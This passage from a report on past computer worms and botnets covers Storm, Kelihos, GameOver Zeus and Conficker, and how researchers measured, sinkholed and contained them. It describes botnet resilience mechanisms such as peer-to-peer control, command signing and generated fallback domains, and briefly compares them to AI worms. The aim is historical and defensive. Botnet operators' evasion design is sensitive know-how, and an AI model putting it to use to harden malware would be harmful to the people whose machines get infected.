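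Automatic updating did more to protect users. In 2004 Microsoft made it the default on Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5 to 90 per cent. In the running example, patching about 86 per cent of vulnerable machines was enough to make the Code Red-like worm die out. A worm as fast as Slammer would still spread if 90 per cent were patched, because its doubling time would still be only about a minute, but it would have a tenth as many machines to infect.

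Mail filtering mattered because nine of the 13 early worms spread only by email, and Nimda spread partly by email. Microsoft introduced its SmartScreen filter in 2003 and reported a year later that it was catching more than 90 per cent of unwanted spam. Google now claims that its filters catch more than 99.9 per cent. Both figures come from the companies themselves and measure spam, so they are only a rough guide to how well the filters stop worms.

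As these defences improved, malware took more work to write. Calleja and colleagues (2018), cited by Halstead and Righetti, estimated that the average malware sample took about one person-month to develop in 2000 and about ten in 2018. ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks and Sasser two person-months. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry and NotPetya took one person-year or more of work by hackers with state-level skills.

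They describe a decline in worms that caused conspicuous damage. Staniford and colleagues had also warned in 2002 of a slow worm that would hide in ordinary traffic and might reach ten million machines unnoticed. Such a worm would probably never receive an $800 million damage estimate, so it would not appear in the dataset.

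## Storm and the peer-to-peer botnets, 2007 to 2017

Slammer had no command channel, so nobody could put it to use after its release. Criminals who wanted to make money from infected computers needed to give them orders for months or years, so they used botnets and worked hard to make them difficult to shut down.

Most of these botnets were not strictly worms. Storm, Kelihos and GameOver Zeus spread mainly through emails, and a person usually had to open an attachment or follow a link. They are still some of the best evidence on whether defenders can shut down a program that runs on hundreds of thousands of machines with no single point of control.

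### Replacing the central server

Early botnets depended on one server. The operator typically posted commands in a chat channel on that server, and every infected machine connected to the channel and carried them out. *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets* (Holz, Steiner and colleagues, 2008) describes the standard response, in which defenders let the malware infect a decoy computer, watched which server it contacted, and had the police or others take that server offline. The botnet's machines stayed infected but received no more commands.

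Operators tried several remedies. In one, known as fast flux, infected machines look up a domain name that the operator rapidly switches among the addresses of other infected machines, which relay the traffic. Blocking any one address then achieves little, but defenders can still seize the name. Some operators therefore wrote programs that generate long lists of new domain names, a technique best known from the Conficker worm.

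A more radical answer was to do without the server. In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected machine keeps a list of other infected machines, its peers, and regularly exchanges orders and updated lists with them. The operator gives a new order to a few machines, which pass it on to the rest. No single seizure cuts off such a network, and the same is true of AI worms with no central control point.

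Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013) point out in *SoK* that this design has its own weakness. The machines must cooperate, but they cannot reliably check who their peers are without a central authority. Defenders can therefore join the network and pose as infected machines.

Operators began to sign their commands so that defenders could not issue their own. The malware carries a key that verifies signatures, and only the operator holds the key that produces them. Signing does not protect the lists of peers, which infected machines have to update among themselves, so defenders fed the machines lists that pointed to sinkholes. Operators then added fallback channels, which a machine tries when it can no longer reach its peers or has gone too long without an update.

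### How Storm's machines found each other

The first Storm email known to Holz and colleagues arrived on 29 December 2006, with New Year's wishes and a copy of the program attached. The name comes from a January 2007 campaign that used news of the European windstorm Kyrill as bait. The researchers counted more than 21 such campaigns, and at times Storm sent more than a tenth of all the spam that reached their decoy email addresses. The websites linked in the emails repackaged the program every minute, making the file harder for antivirus software to recognise.

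Storm's machines found one another through Overnet, an existing file-sharing network that still had many ordinary users. Overnet had no central index. Each participant had a random identification number, and the software converted each search term into a number too. To find a file, a computer queried participants whose numbers were closer and closer to the term's number, until it found some that stored the entry for that term.

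Storm's operators used these entries to pass messages to infected computers. The program calculated a search term from the date and a random number between 0 and 31, which gave 32 possible terms a day. The operators could calculate the same terms in advance and publish entries under them. An entry looked like the name of a video file but apparently encoded the address of a control machine, which the infected computer contacted for orders. Storm also set each computer's clock by an internet time service, so that they all used the same date.

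The researchers could collect the terms without understanding the formula. They ran Storm on an isolated computer, recorded what it searched for, reset the computer and repeated this until they had all 32. They could also learn the terms for future days by setting the computer's clock forward.

In October 2007 the operators began moving Storm to a private network that worked like Overnet but encrypted its messages. The encryption kept out ordinary file-sharers, so every participant was now an infected machine or a researcher, which made Storm easier to count.

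### How large Storm was

Claims about Storm's size in 2007 ranged from tens of thousands to tens of millions of machines. Holz and colleagues were the first to count the machines from inside the network. Earlier measurements, they wrote, relied on indirect signs such as the amount of spam that infected machines seemed to be sending.

The researchers' crawler, a program that requested each participant's list of known peers, covered all of Overnet in 20 to 40 seconds. Between October 2007 and early February 2008 it found 45,000 to 80,000 participants online at a time. Many were ordinary users, so this was an upper limit on Storm's presence there. To find a lower limit, the researchers added about 17 million fake participants, all running on one computer, so that other computers' searches and publications passed through them. They saw 5,000 to 6,000 computers a day publishing entries in Storm's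 characteristic form. On the private network they counted between 5,000 and 40,000 machines online at a time, and the number rose sharply after a wave of Christmas and New Year emails.

Different counting methods explain much of the disagreement. In October 2007 the crawler recorded about 1.78 million internet addresses on Overnet but only 427,000 identification numbers, and never more than 80,000 participants at once. A count of addresses over the month would have been more than 20 times the number of participants online at any moment. Infected computers that changed addresses had inflated the counts of Code Red in the same way.

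A botnet of tens of millions of machines is hard to reconcile with any of these numbers. Storm may have been larger in the summer of 2007, before the crawls began, and crawlers miss some machines behind home routers and firewalls. For the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, Rossow and colleagues later found three times as many addresses by waiting for machines to contact them as by crawling. But even if the crawls of Storm missed machines at the same rate, a count of 80,000 would rise only to 240,000.

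### Disrupting Storm

Holz and colleagues also tested two ways of cutting Storm's machines off from their orders. They first tried to surround a search term with fake participants, so that every search for it would end at a machine they controlled. This failed because Overnet stored copies of an entry across the whole network, not just near the term's number.

Researchers flooded a search term used by Storm with false entries. In rounds of about five seconds, they tried to publish these entries on some 2,200 participants in the network, and about 400 accepted them. Within minutes, Storm's own entries had almost vanished from normal search results. A search that asked every participant could still find them, and they returned to normal results when the flooding stopped. To block Storm's communications, defenders would have had to flood all its terms for as long as the operators kept publishing.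 There were about 1,000 terms a day because many versions of Storm were in circulation.

Storm had a worse flaw. It did not sign its commands, so anyone could make the infected machines run a program of their choice, as researchers showed at a conference in December 2008. Defenders could in principle have used this to remove Storm. Rossow and colleagues report that researchers considered remote disinfection unethical because a mistake could damage the computers, but thought it might become necessary if other methods failed. Welchia had shown how such a repair could go wrong. Police later sent a removal program to machines infected with Emotet, but they controlled its servers and acted under legal authority.

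Storm faded during 2008 without a decisive takedown. Its private network had already settled at 15,000 to 30,000 machines in January. Two more botnets followed, Waledac in December 2008 and Kelihos in late 2010. Rossow and colleagues describe Waledac as Storm's presumed successor and Kelihos as Waledac's. If they are right, Storm ended mainly because its operators replaced it.

### Testing every peer-to-peer botnet

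By 2012 operators had improved on Storm. Rossow and colleagues studied all the peer-to-peer botnets active that November, eleven networks in four families. They mapped the networks, built prototype attacks and tested them on the live botnets.

Researchers could map all eleven botnets, but the number of machines they found depended heavily on the method. Crawling the larger Sality network found about 22,000 addresses in a day. A sensor, a fake peer that waits for infected machines to make contact, recorded 912,000 in the same network. Most infected computers sit behind a router or firewall that blocks incoming connections, so a crawler cannot reach them, but they can still contact a sensor. Changing addresses inflated the sensor counts. For Zeus, which gives each machine a fixed identification number, the sensor recorded 193,000 addresses but only about 140,000 machines.

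| Family | Addresses seen in 24 hours | Fallback channel | Result of the sinkholing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | 15,000 (crawler only) | Rapidly changing addresses | Easy to cut off, but the operators often changed its encryption and protocol |
| ZeroAccess | 1.4 million (second version) | None | Prototype could replace a machine's whole list of peers |
| Zeus (peer-to-peer version) | 193,000 | 1,000 generated domains a week | Only temporary success unless defenders also block the domains |
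| Sality | 1.0 million | None | Defenders could add sinkholes but not remove well-rated peers from most machines |

Sality resisted sinkholing best because each infected machine rated its peers by whether they answered correctly, and replaced only those with poor ratings. The researchers earned good ratings for their sinkholes by following the protocol exactly, but this did not displace the genuine peers. They found one way to disable a well-rated entry, which was to send a forged message that changed its port number. This worked only on machines that accept incoming connections, and fewer than 1 per cent of the addresses the sensor saw in Sality had answered the crawler.

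Rossow and colleagues found that every botnet they studied was vulnerable to at least one of the attacks they modelled, and they could isolate individual machines in all the active families. However, machines that accept incoming connections soon recovered because their old peers contacted them again, so an attack would have to reach almost the whole network at once to have a lasting effect.

A botnet's resistance to attack also did not predict how long it lasted. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived families, although its peer lists were the easiest to overwrite. Miner, a bitcoin-mining botnet, accepted new peers without deleting old ones, so defenders could not isolate its machines by overwriting their peer lists. It stopped after eight months, the shortest life in the study. Some botnets may have survived mainly because nobody had seriously tried to remove them, and others ended although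 their peer networks still worked.

### Kelihos

Kelihos mainly sent spam and stole personal data. Its machines gave priority to the newest peers they heard about, and anyone could send them a full list of new peers. Defenders contacted the machines they could reach and replaced their peer lists with sinkhole addresses, which the machines then passed on to others. This cut off the first version in September 2011 and the second in March 2012. The machines did not try their fallback channel as long as the sinkholes kept answering.

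A third version of Kelihos was nevertheless running in 2012, with almost the same protocol and the same weakness. The operators had started again by infecting enough other machines, not by recovering the ones they lost, and this took little work because they reused the code. Rossow and colleagues expected a third sinkholing to succeed like the first two. It did in February 2013, when the security company CrowdStrike cut off the third version during a conference presentation, but Kelihos soon returned to sending spam.

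The botnets stopped only in April 2017, when Spanish police arrested their Russian operator, Peter Levashov, while he was on holiday in Barcelona, and US authorities diverted the infected machines to their own servers. Levashov pleaded guilty in an American court the following year. The earlier takedowns had failed only in that they left him free to build another botnet.

### GameOver Zeus

Zeus, a program for stealing bank passwords, was sold to criminals as a kit. Its early versions reported to central servers, which the security community learned to track and block routinely, according to *Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here* (Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues). In September 2011 a group in Russia and Ukraine started running a private peer-to-peer version, GameOver Zeus. Microsoft seized the domain names of dozens of Zeus botnets in March 2012, but the peer-to-peer version was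 unaffected (Krebs on Security, 2014).

The operators put several layers between themselves and the infected machines. Ordinary peers exchanged updates, a selected few relayed stolen data and commands, and the operators' own servers sat behind these relays. A machine that had received no update for seven days tried a built-in list of addresses, then looked for commands at 1,000 generated domain names, which changed every week. The program also blocked any address that contacted it too often, which slowed researchers.

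Defenders had tried to take over GameOver Zeus before 2014 and failed. A participant in the final operation told Krebs on Security (2014) that during the first attempt, defenders had not known about the relay layer, through which the machines could still reach the operators. The operators studied these attacks, and what researchers published about them, and strengthened the network each time. The participant thought the operators had sometimes overreacted and added features that defenders could later use against them. Rossow and colleagues deliberately left out details that would have let operators harden their botnets.

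The successful operation began on 30 May 2014, with police forces, companies and universities acting together against every channel:

- **Peers.** Defenders spread a list of peers that led infected machines to sinkholes and kept the operators from introducing new peers. Addis and Garrick (2014), in *Botnet Takedowns*, a presentation by people from the Shadowserver Foundation and Britain's National Crime Agency, call this a replay attack. In such an attack, someone sends a genuine message again without having to forge a signature. Rossow and colleagues had found that Zeus's commands were open to replay.
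- **Fallback domains.** Researchers had worked out how the program generated its domain names, so they could list the names in advance. US courts ordered the registries for .com, .net, .org, .biz and .info to divert them to sinkholes, and the Russian registry blocked the .ru names. Courts also made 20 US internet providers block the domains, in case some slipped through.
- **Servers.** Police seized servers in 11 countries. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) explains that the operators would otherwise have been able to fight back in the first few hours.

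Defenders had to do all this at once. If they had taken over only the peers, the infected machines would have switched to the domains within a week or so. Blocking only the domains would have left the operators able to use the peers. The defenders had prepared for a counterattack, but none came.

Estimates of the botnet's size again differed widely. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* (2014) gives 500,000 to 1 million infected computers and losses of more than $100 million. CrowdStrike counted more than 2 million and called this a lower bound, but also warned that researchers' own tools and disruptive attacks had left a lot of strange data in the network. The sinkholes recorded about 200,000 machines in early June. That is close to the 140,000 that Rossow and colleagues saw in a day, so the figure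 probably includes only machines active over a short period and leaves out many that were infected but switched off.

### What remained after the takedown

In July the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that all or nearly all active infected machines now communicated only with the substitute server (*Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*, 2014). The botnet was almost fully contained, but most of the machines were still infected. Their number had fallen by 31 per cent in a month, from 200,407 to 137,863, according to the trade magazine CRN (*DOJ: Cryptolocker Trojan Is Now Out Of Commission*).

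At that rate the number of infected machines would halve about every eight weeks, leaving some 2,400 after a year. The real decline was probably slower, because attentive owners would have cleaned their machines first, leaving those whose owners were less attentive. Publicity helped in some places. Addis and Garrick report that the number of British addresses reaching the sinkhole fell by two thirds, along with a "massive uptake" of antivirus tools.

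Defenders also had to keep the containment going, because the infected machines could still generate 1,000 new domain names every week, and the operators needed only one of those names to send commands again. Addis and Garrick ended their talk by asking what would happen when the court orders expired.

The operators did not get the old network back, but they tried again with a new version of GameOver Zeus, which appeared in spam on 10 July 2014. Dell SecureWorks' *Gameover Zeus Re-Emerges Without Peer-to-Peer Capability* (2014) describes it as relying on central servers and a new set of generated domains. By 1 August the new botnet was a small fraction of the size of the original, with almost 10,000 infected computers according to Softpedia's *Almost 10,000 bots attempt to contact security firm sinkhole* (2014).

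The United States charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian, as an administrator of GameOver Zeus, and the FBI offered $3 million for his capture. According to Nautilus' *The $100 Million Bot Heist*, Russian officials declined to arrest or extradite him. The article, adapted from a book by the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, calls the takedown a significant but possibly temporary setback, since the criminal business model still worked and other ransomware quickly followed. That is a fair judgement of the crime, but the takedown of the botnet itself lasted longer than any of the early Kelihos takedowns, even without an arrest, perhaps because GameOver Zeus was a much more elaborate system to rebuild.

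### The work of keeping a botnet alive

Peer-to-peer botnets kept working well when they lost individual machines, but their operators still had to replace the machines that owners cleaned or threw away. Rossow and colleagues recorded up to 25,000 new infections a day in Zeus, when about 140,000 machines were active daily. The participant in the 2014 takeover told Krebs on Security that the operators "had to reinfect new machines all the time". The operators used spam from another botnet, Cutwail, and had automated most of the work.

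When the takeover began, Cutwail's spam almost stopped and the Danish company Heimdal Security saw new GameOver Zeus infections drop to zero. From then on, the botnet could only shrink, and in June it lost about 2,000 machines a day, far fewer than the 25,000 a day that had joined at the busiest times in 2012. Many of those infections had probably been short-lived, while a core of neglected computers stayed infected for much longer.

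The operators also had to keep the program ahead of antivirus software and repair their own mistakes. One version of GameOver Zeus had a fault that stopped it from receiving updates from its peers, so the operators had to register some of the fallback domains to reach it. Without those domains, they could have lost control of the affected machines.

Code Red returned every month because each copy found new victims by itself. GameOver Zeus had a far better command channel, but it depended on people to keep sending the emails that spread it. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, spread by itself and later gained a peer-to-peer channel as a backup.

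## Conficker and its unfinished clean-up, 2008 onwards

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and, like Slammer, could enter computers without help from their users. It also had a command channel. Over the next five months its creators released four new versions, mostly in response to defenders' actions, and then stopped. By then a group of companies and researchers had cut most of the infected machines off from the creators, but millions of machines were still infected, and some still are.

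### Four weeks after the patch

Conficker used a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. Microsoft released a patch on 23 October 2008 without waiting for its monthly update, because attackers were already using the flaw and a worm could use it too. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, traces one early attack to a South Korean computer in August. Conficker appeared four weeks after the patch. In January 2009 the security company Qualys estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

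Aben (2009), in *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*, recorded Conficker's first hours by monitoring traffic to a large block of mostly unused addresses, as researchers had done for Code Red. Before the outbreak, 1,000 to 2,000 addresses an hour were probing the port that Conficker attacked, and by the late afternoon of 21 November the figure had risen to nearly 115,000.

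The worm's random number generator apparently had a fault, as Code Red's had, and could produce only a quarter of all internet addresses. Aben used this to work out how the worm was spreading. Normally about 25 per cent of the addresses probing the port lay in that quarter. In the first few hours, the share among newly probing addresses jumped to more than 70 per cent, so random probing was the main route at the start. The share then fell slowly, partly because Conficker also searched each victim's local network and could reach machines there that its random probes could not.

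The second version, B, appeared on 29 December. It copied itself to USB drives and guessed weak passwords on shared folders, so it could now infect computers that had the patch. People who saved their files to a USB drive and then cleaned the computer reinfected it when they plugged the drive back in. The worm infected hospital equipment and computers in the British, French and German militaries.

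### Registering the names first

Every day, each infected machine calculated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact a server at each one. The worm's creators could calculate the same list in advance, so they needed to register only one name and put their instructions there. Version A spread its names over five top-level domains (the endings of internet addresses, such as .com), and version B used eight.

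Researchers soon worked out the formula and could calculate future lists of domain names. If they registered a name before Conficker's authors did, the infected machines contacted a sinkhole instead. Unlike Storm, Conficker accepted only files that its authors had signed. Defenders who held a name could therefore count the machines that contacted it, but could not send them a removal program of the kind police later sent to machines infected with Emotet.

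Defenders had recently tried the same method against Srizbi, a large spam botnet. The security company FireEye registered Srizbi's domain names for about two weeks in late 2008, but the operators regained control when FireEye could no longer afford to continue. By January 2009 a small company, Support Intelligence, was paying to register 500 Conficker names a day, according to Piscitello's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010). It asked for help from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, where Piscitello worked.

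On 3 February, ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI, several researchers and the registries for .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz met in Atlanta. A registry keeps the official list of names under a top-level domain, so it can block names without buying them. ICANN waived its usual fees, which according to The Rendon Group nobody had asked it to do before. The Chinese registry joined soon afterwards and blocked every name under .cn. On 12 February the partners announced what became the Conficker Working Group, and Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the conviction of the worm's authors. By that day the group had registered every name for the next ten days.

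### Fifty thousand names

Conficker's creators were evidently following the defenders' work. Version B used a cryptographic method that researchers had published only in October 2008. Another version, which appeared four days after the Working Group's announcement, could receive updates without relying on domain names. Security companies labelled the versions differently, and this section uses the Working Group's letters.

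| Version | First seen | What the authors changed | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | First release, with 250 names a day under 5 top-level domains | Microsoft had released the patch |
| B | 29 December 2008 | Added USB drives and password guessing, 3 more top-level domains, and a built-in copy of a file that A had downloaded | The website that hosted the file had moved it, which slowed A |
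| B++ | 16 February 2009 | Could receive updates without a domain name | The Working Group was blocking all 250 names |
| C | Late February 2009 | 50,000 names a day under about 110 top-level domains, and a peer-to-peer channel | The Working Group was still blocking the names |
| E | 7 April 2009 | Used the peer-to-peer channel to install other criminals' programs | The Working Group had blocked the 50,000 names |

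Version C reached infected machines as an update, so Conficker's authors first had to get past the group's blocking of the domain names on the old list. Some machines received the update on 5 March. On 10 and 17 March, human error left unregistered some names that the group had meant to register, and the malware's authors updated more machines. On 19 March one member of the group wrote to the others, "We've lost the battle from a/b to c". In all, nearly a million machines were moved to C.

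Machines running Conficker C would not start using the long list of domain names until 1 April, a date set in its code. This gave the defenders a few weeks to persuade more than 100 registries to block the names. Most of these registries were in charge of a single country's domain. ICANN had never tried to reach them all in an emergency, and some of the contact details it held were wrong. Some registries would not block names without a court order, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Most agreed, and on 1 April the group blocked all the names. The disaster that newspapers and television had predicted did not happen.

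A week later Conficker's authors sent out version E through the peer-to-peer channel, which still worked despite the blocking of domain names. It installed Waledac, a spam program presumed to be Storm's successor, and a fake antivirus program that asked the user for money. E deleted itself on 3 May and left C in place. The authors have apparently released nothing since. *Conficker* (Prince, 2010) reported that Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure called the worm a "headless botnet" in April 2010.

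### Why the defenders' work grew faster

Conficker's authors could lengthen the list of domain names by changing a number in the program and adding more top-level domains. The defenders then had to block 200 times as many names and get agreement from the operators of about 14 times as many top-level domains. One of the defenders wrote in SecurityWeek that the earlier 250 names a day had been almost manageable by hand.

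The bigger difficulty was avoiding mistakes. If the defenders missed one name in every million, they would miss one about every 11 years at 250 names a day, but one every 20 days at 50,000 a day. They would also have had to avoid mistakes at registries they did not control, some of which needed a court order first. Piscitello points out that with a new list every day, even one day's delay can be too long.

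Some domain names on the list already belonged to someone. Version B's list for 13 March included a domain owned by Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected machines might have overloaded it if the airline had not redirected the traffic to a sinkhole. People had to investigate each case to decide whether the owner was legitimate. The Working Group shut down a few genuine websites by mistake and restored them quickly. It had no legal authority over any of these domains beyond the registries' own powers.

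The long list also made it harder for Conficker's authors to reach their own machines. Each machine running C tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so if it picked them at random, one name the group missed would reach about 1 per cent of the machines that day. To reach half of them in a day, the authors would have had to register about 69 names (ln 0.5/ln 0.99). With the shorter lists, one name could reach every machine that was online. The peer-to-peer channel largely removed this disadvantage, because the first 1 per cent could pass an update on to the others. Some members of the group suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy to exhaust them while the authors relied on the peer-to-peer channel.

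Piscitello concludes that blocking domain names "does not scale". Conficker's creators could easily have increased the number of names again, while the registries were not paid for their work and some were already tired of it. By the end of 2009, several country registries had indicated they would no longer block names for Conficker C.

### The Working Group's verdict on itself

The group listed 30 members, including Microsoft, ICANN, the registries, antivirus companies that normally competed, Facebook, Georgia Tech and the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks malware. Most participants were volunteers with other jobs, and many already knew each other from earlier campaigns, much like the Unix specialists who had dealt with the Morris worm. As the mailing list grew, reaching at least 300 people by late March 2009, decisions became difficult, and some members worried that the worm's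 authors were reading it. In mid-March the group split into smaller teams for tasks such as analysing the worm, registering domain names and running the sinkholes.

Governments contributed little. One member of the Conficker Working Group described the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although it paid the research institute SRI International for some of the best analysis of the worm. China cooperated more readily than the group expected, but sharing sinkhole data between China and the United States caused conflict.

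The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Conficker Working Group. Nearly all thought they had kept Conficker's authors from using the botnet. Those who regarded cleaning the infected machines as a goal used phrases such as "absolute failure", while others thought it had never been realistic. Members also reviewed the draft report, so it is close to a self-assessment, and their criticism of the clean-up is therefore more convincing than their favourable view of how well they controlled the botnet.

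The favourable judgement holds for versions A and B, which made up most of the botnet. After the mistakes in March, the group knew of no other case in which Conficker's authors had reached those machines. The judgement does not hold for version C, which the authors used in April to install version E. It is also hard to know how much the group prevented, because the authors don't seem to have tried very hard. Several members thought that determined authors would have found a gap. Others thought the publicity had frightened them off, or that they had only ever wanted to rent the machines out.

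Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) report in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that almost a million people bought the fake antivirus program for $50 to $100, and that in 2011 police arrested several people connected with the $72 million scheme. Most of the sales probably came through channels other than Conficker, since only about a million machines were running Conficker C and few of their owners can have paid.

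The Conficker Working Group never settled how its work would end. If it stopped registering domain names, the worm's creators could regain control of millions of machines, so it had to continue for as long as the machines stayed infected. Members told The Rendon Group that they wished they had prepared for a long campaign, and many complained of exhaustion. One believed that Zeus, another botnet, had grown so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker".

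### How many machines

Estimates of Conficker's size ranged from about 3 million to 15 million computers, partly because people counted different things. According to ABC News' *Is Conficker Finally History?*, roughly 3 million computers were infected on any given day, while the 15 million figure included computers whose owners had already cleaned them.

Aben compared two ways of counting infections for 25 January 2009. A sinkhole recorded 1.51 million addresses, and the block of unused addresses received probes from 1.27 million, but only about 581,000 addresses appeared in both. Each method must have missed many infected machines, and some were probably missed by both. If the two counts were independent, the overlap would imply about 3.3 million infected addresses (1.51 million × 1.27 million/581,000). This is likely to be somewhat too high, because some of the probes came from other programs,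 but it is close to the 3 million that ABC News gives.

Address counts over longer periods are less reliable, as they were for Code Red and Storm. The sinkholes recorded 223 million different addresses during 2009. Address counts can also miss machines, since a whole company may share one address. For late 2009, The Rendon Group gives 5 to 13 million computers behind about 6 million addresses.

### Six years of sinkhole data

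Asghari and colleagues used the Working Group's sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how quickly people clean infected machines when nobody is working against them. This is impossible for most botnets, because the number of infected machines depends on what the operators do as well as what the owners do. Conficker's creators had abandoned it, and nearly all the worldwide measures against it dated from early 2009, so later changes mostly reflected owners cleaning or replacing their computers.

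To compare countries, the researchers counted addresses per hour rather than per week. A Dutch internet customer could keep the same address for months, while a German one typically got a new address every day, so a weekly count would have made Germany look much worse. An hourly count misses machines that are switched off but treats countries more equally. The researchers then divided the count by the number of broadband subscribers. They discarded the tenth of the weekly readings that differed most from the surrounding weeks, because sinkhole failures had caused sudden drops. They also left out India, where providers put many customers behind one address, and Malaysia, where something seemed to be blocking the traffic, which left 62 countries.

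The number of infected machines followed a similar course almost everywhere, with fast growth, a plateau and a slow decline. For each country the researchers fitted a curve in two parts, with t in weeks:

- up to the peak at time t_P, bots(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t−t₀)))
- after the peak, bots(t) = H·e^(−γ(t−t_P))

The first part is the S-shaped curve of the simple epidemic model, where r is the growth rate, K the level at which growth would level off and t₀ the midpoint. In the second part, the number falls from its peak H by a constant percentage each week. The researchers also tried standard epidemic models, but these assume that rates stay constant for years. For some countries, several sets of values also fitted those models equally well. The simpler curve explained at least 95 per cent of the variation in every country, but it describes what happened without explaining why. Its γ is the net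 rate of decline, after subtracting new infections, whereas γ in the epidemic model was the rate of cleaning alone.

Infections peaked at the end of 2010 in the typical country, two years after the patch. The median decay rate γ was 0.009 a week, so the number of infected machines fell by 37 per cent a year (1 − e^(−0.009×52)) and halved about every 18 months. The decline was about 23 per cent a year in the slowest countries and more than 50 per cent in the fastest. GameOver Zeus lost almost as large a share in the first month after its takedown as Conficker typically lost in a year, probably because GameOver Zeus was no longer gaining new machines, while Conficker was still spreading by itself. Owners were removing Conficker only slightly faster than it spread, so cleaning was barely above the threshold at which a worm dies out.

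Nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker after six years. In many countries the worm declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it could infect. Replacing old computers at the average rate would have removed the worm faster, even with no other clean-up, so the owners of the remaining infected machines were slower than average to replace theirs.

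### Whether national clean-up centres helped

By 2011 six of the countries in the study (Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands) had national programmes to clean infected computers. A typical programme collected data from sinkholes, told internet providers which customers had infected machines and offered those customers removal tools or a call centre. International bodies recommended this approach.

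Asghari and colleagues found that the six countries' programmes had no visible effect on the growth, peak or decline of infections. The six countries' rates of decline were spread among those of the other countries, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.54). In 2010, between 64 and 89 per cent of the infected machines in the six countries were on the networks of consumer internet providers, so infections in companies and universities, which the programmes did not cover, are unlikely to explain the result.

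With only six countries and such wide variation, the test could have missed a modest benefit. The result also reflects how the programmes worked in practice. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands told the researchers that they had passed the Conficker data to the providers. The providers may have done little with it, because contacting customers costs money and the Working Group had reduced the incentive to clean up by making the botnet harmless.

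Conficker still put the owners of infected computers at risk, because it switched off Windows updates and security software and so left the computers open to other malware. At the end of 2014 the researchers compared six weeks of Conficker data with data from the GameOver Zeus sinkhole. About 284,000 of the 1.9 million GameOver Zeus IP addresses, or 15 per cent, also appeared in the Conficker data. This figure is uncertain because computers can change or share addresses, and a day-by-day comparison gave 6 per cent. Even 6 per cent is a high overlap, given that each botnet had infected only a small percentage of internet users.

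Other differences between countries mattered much more. A country's technological development and software piracy rate together explained 78 per cent of the variation in peak Conficker infection rates among XP and Vista users. At the same level of development, countries with high piracy rates had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low rates. Many people with unlicensed copies of Windows switched off automatic updates for fear that an update would disable their copy. The researchers recommended installing security updates by default on every machine, including unlicensed ones.

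The researchers were more hopeful about Finland, where the authorities and providers had notified owners and cleaned machines since 2005 and infection rates were consistently low. Finland is also rich and well connected, so its programme may explain only part of its success. Two North American providers with fairly low infection peaks told the researchers that they notified customers about Conficker, but some customers ignored repeated messages and others were soon reinfected.

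### What remained after the authors stopped

People made every change that helped Conficker evade defenders, usually within weeks of a new countermeasure. After April 2009 the worm kept blocking security websites and switching off updates, as programmed, but it could not devise responses to anything new. By 30 March 2009 researchers had found a way to recognise infected machines over a network, and popular scanning tools soon included it. After 1 April a member of the Working Group made a web page that displayed images from security websites, so users who could not see them knew they were probably infected. These methods kept working because nobody changed the worm to defeat them.

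Addresses infected with C, the most advanced version, fell from more than a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December, while A and B stayed at about 6 million. The Rendon Group lists ways for C to update machines that already had Conficker but none for infecting new ones, which would explain the fall. Piscitello's summary instead gives C the same ways of spreading as B. If The Rendon Group is right, C's command channel, the best of any version, did not stop the number of infected machines from falling without new infections, and the older versions survived because they could still spread.

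The decline of Conficker A and B seems to have slowed after the study ended. DomainTools' *Conficker and a Brief Tutorial on Working With SIE Channel 80*, written nearly seven years after the outbreak, reports more than 700,000 infected addresses and notes that traffic to the sinkholes had largely levelled off. Trend Micro, an antivirus company, detected the worm more than 20,000 times a month throughout 2016 and 2017, with little change. The latest worldwide estimate appears to be 500,000 machines in 2019. If the total had kept falling by 37 per cent a year from a million in 2014, fewer than 100,000 machines would have been left by 2019, or about 270,000 at the rate of the slowest countries. The comparison is rough because the estimates come from different methods, but a slowdown would be expected, as with GameOver Zeus, once the remaining machines were mostly neglected ones.

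Many of the surviving infections are in places that are hard to clean even when the owners want to. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) examines a Conficker infection at the German nuclear power plant Gundremmingen in 2016. Carhart and Hoff (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT*, report that Conficker is still spreading in factories and other industrial sites through the same flaw as in 2008. Both work for Dragos, a company that sells help with such infections, and they give no worldwide count. Their evidence comes from sites that asked for help, so it shows that the problem persists but not how common it is. Carhart (2026), in *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026*, writes that it is "not uncommon" for such sites to have 10 to 70 worms at once.

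Industrial computers often run Windows XP because the equipment they control is meant to last for decades. Replacing one can require the vendor's approval and a long shutdown, and sometimes the vendor no longer exists. Modern antivirus software does not run on these systems, and maintenance contracts may forbid installing it anyway. Even an approved patch may have to wait for a shutdown that comes once or twice a year. Conficker can still reach a site that is disconnected from the internet, because technicians bring in USB drives and laptops that have been at other sites. Carhart and Hoff often see sites reinfected this way after a clean-up, and some customers call Dragos only after a second or third attempt has failed.

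They warn that the usual office procedure of taking an infected machine offline and reinstalling it can stop production or endanger people, and may do more harm than the worm. Ignoring the worm is also risky, since its traffic can slow old networks and crash ageing machines. They advise each site to choose between cleaning at once, waiting for a planned shutdown, and leaving the worm in place while recording the risk in writing and continuing to monitor it.

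## Stuxnet's spread beyond its target, 2009 to 2012

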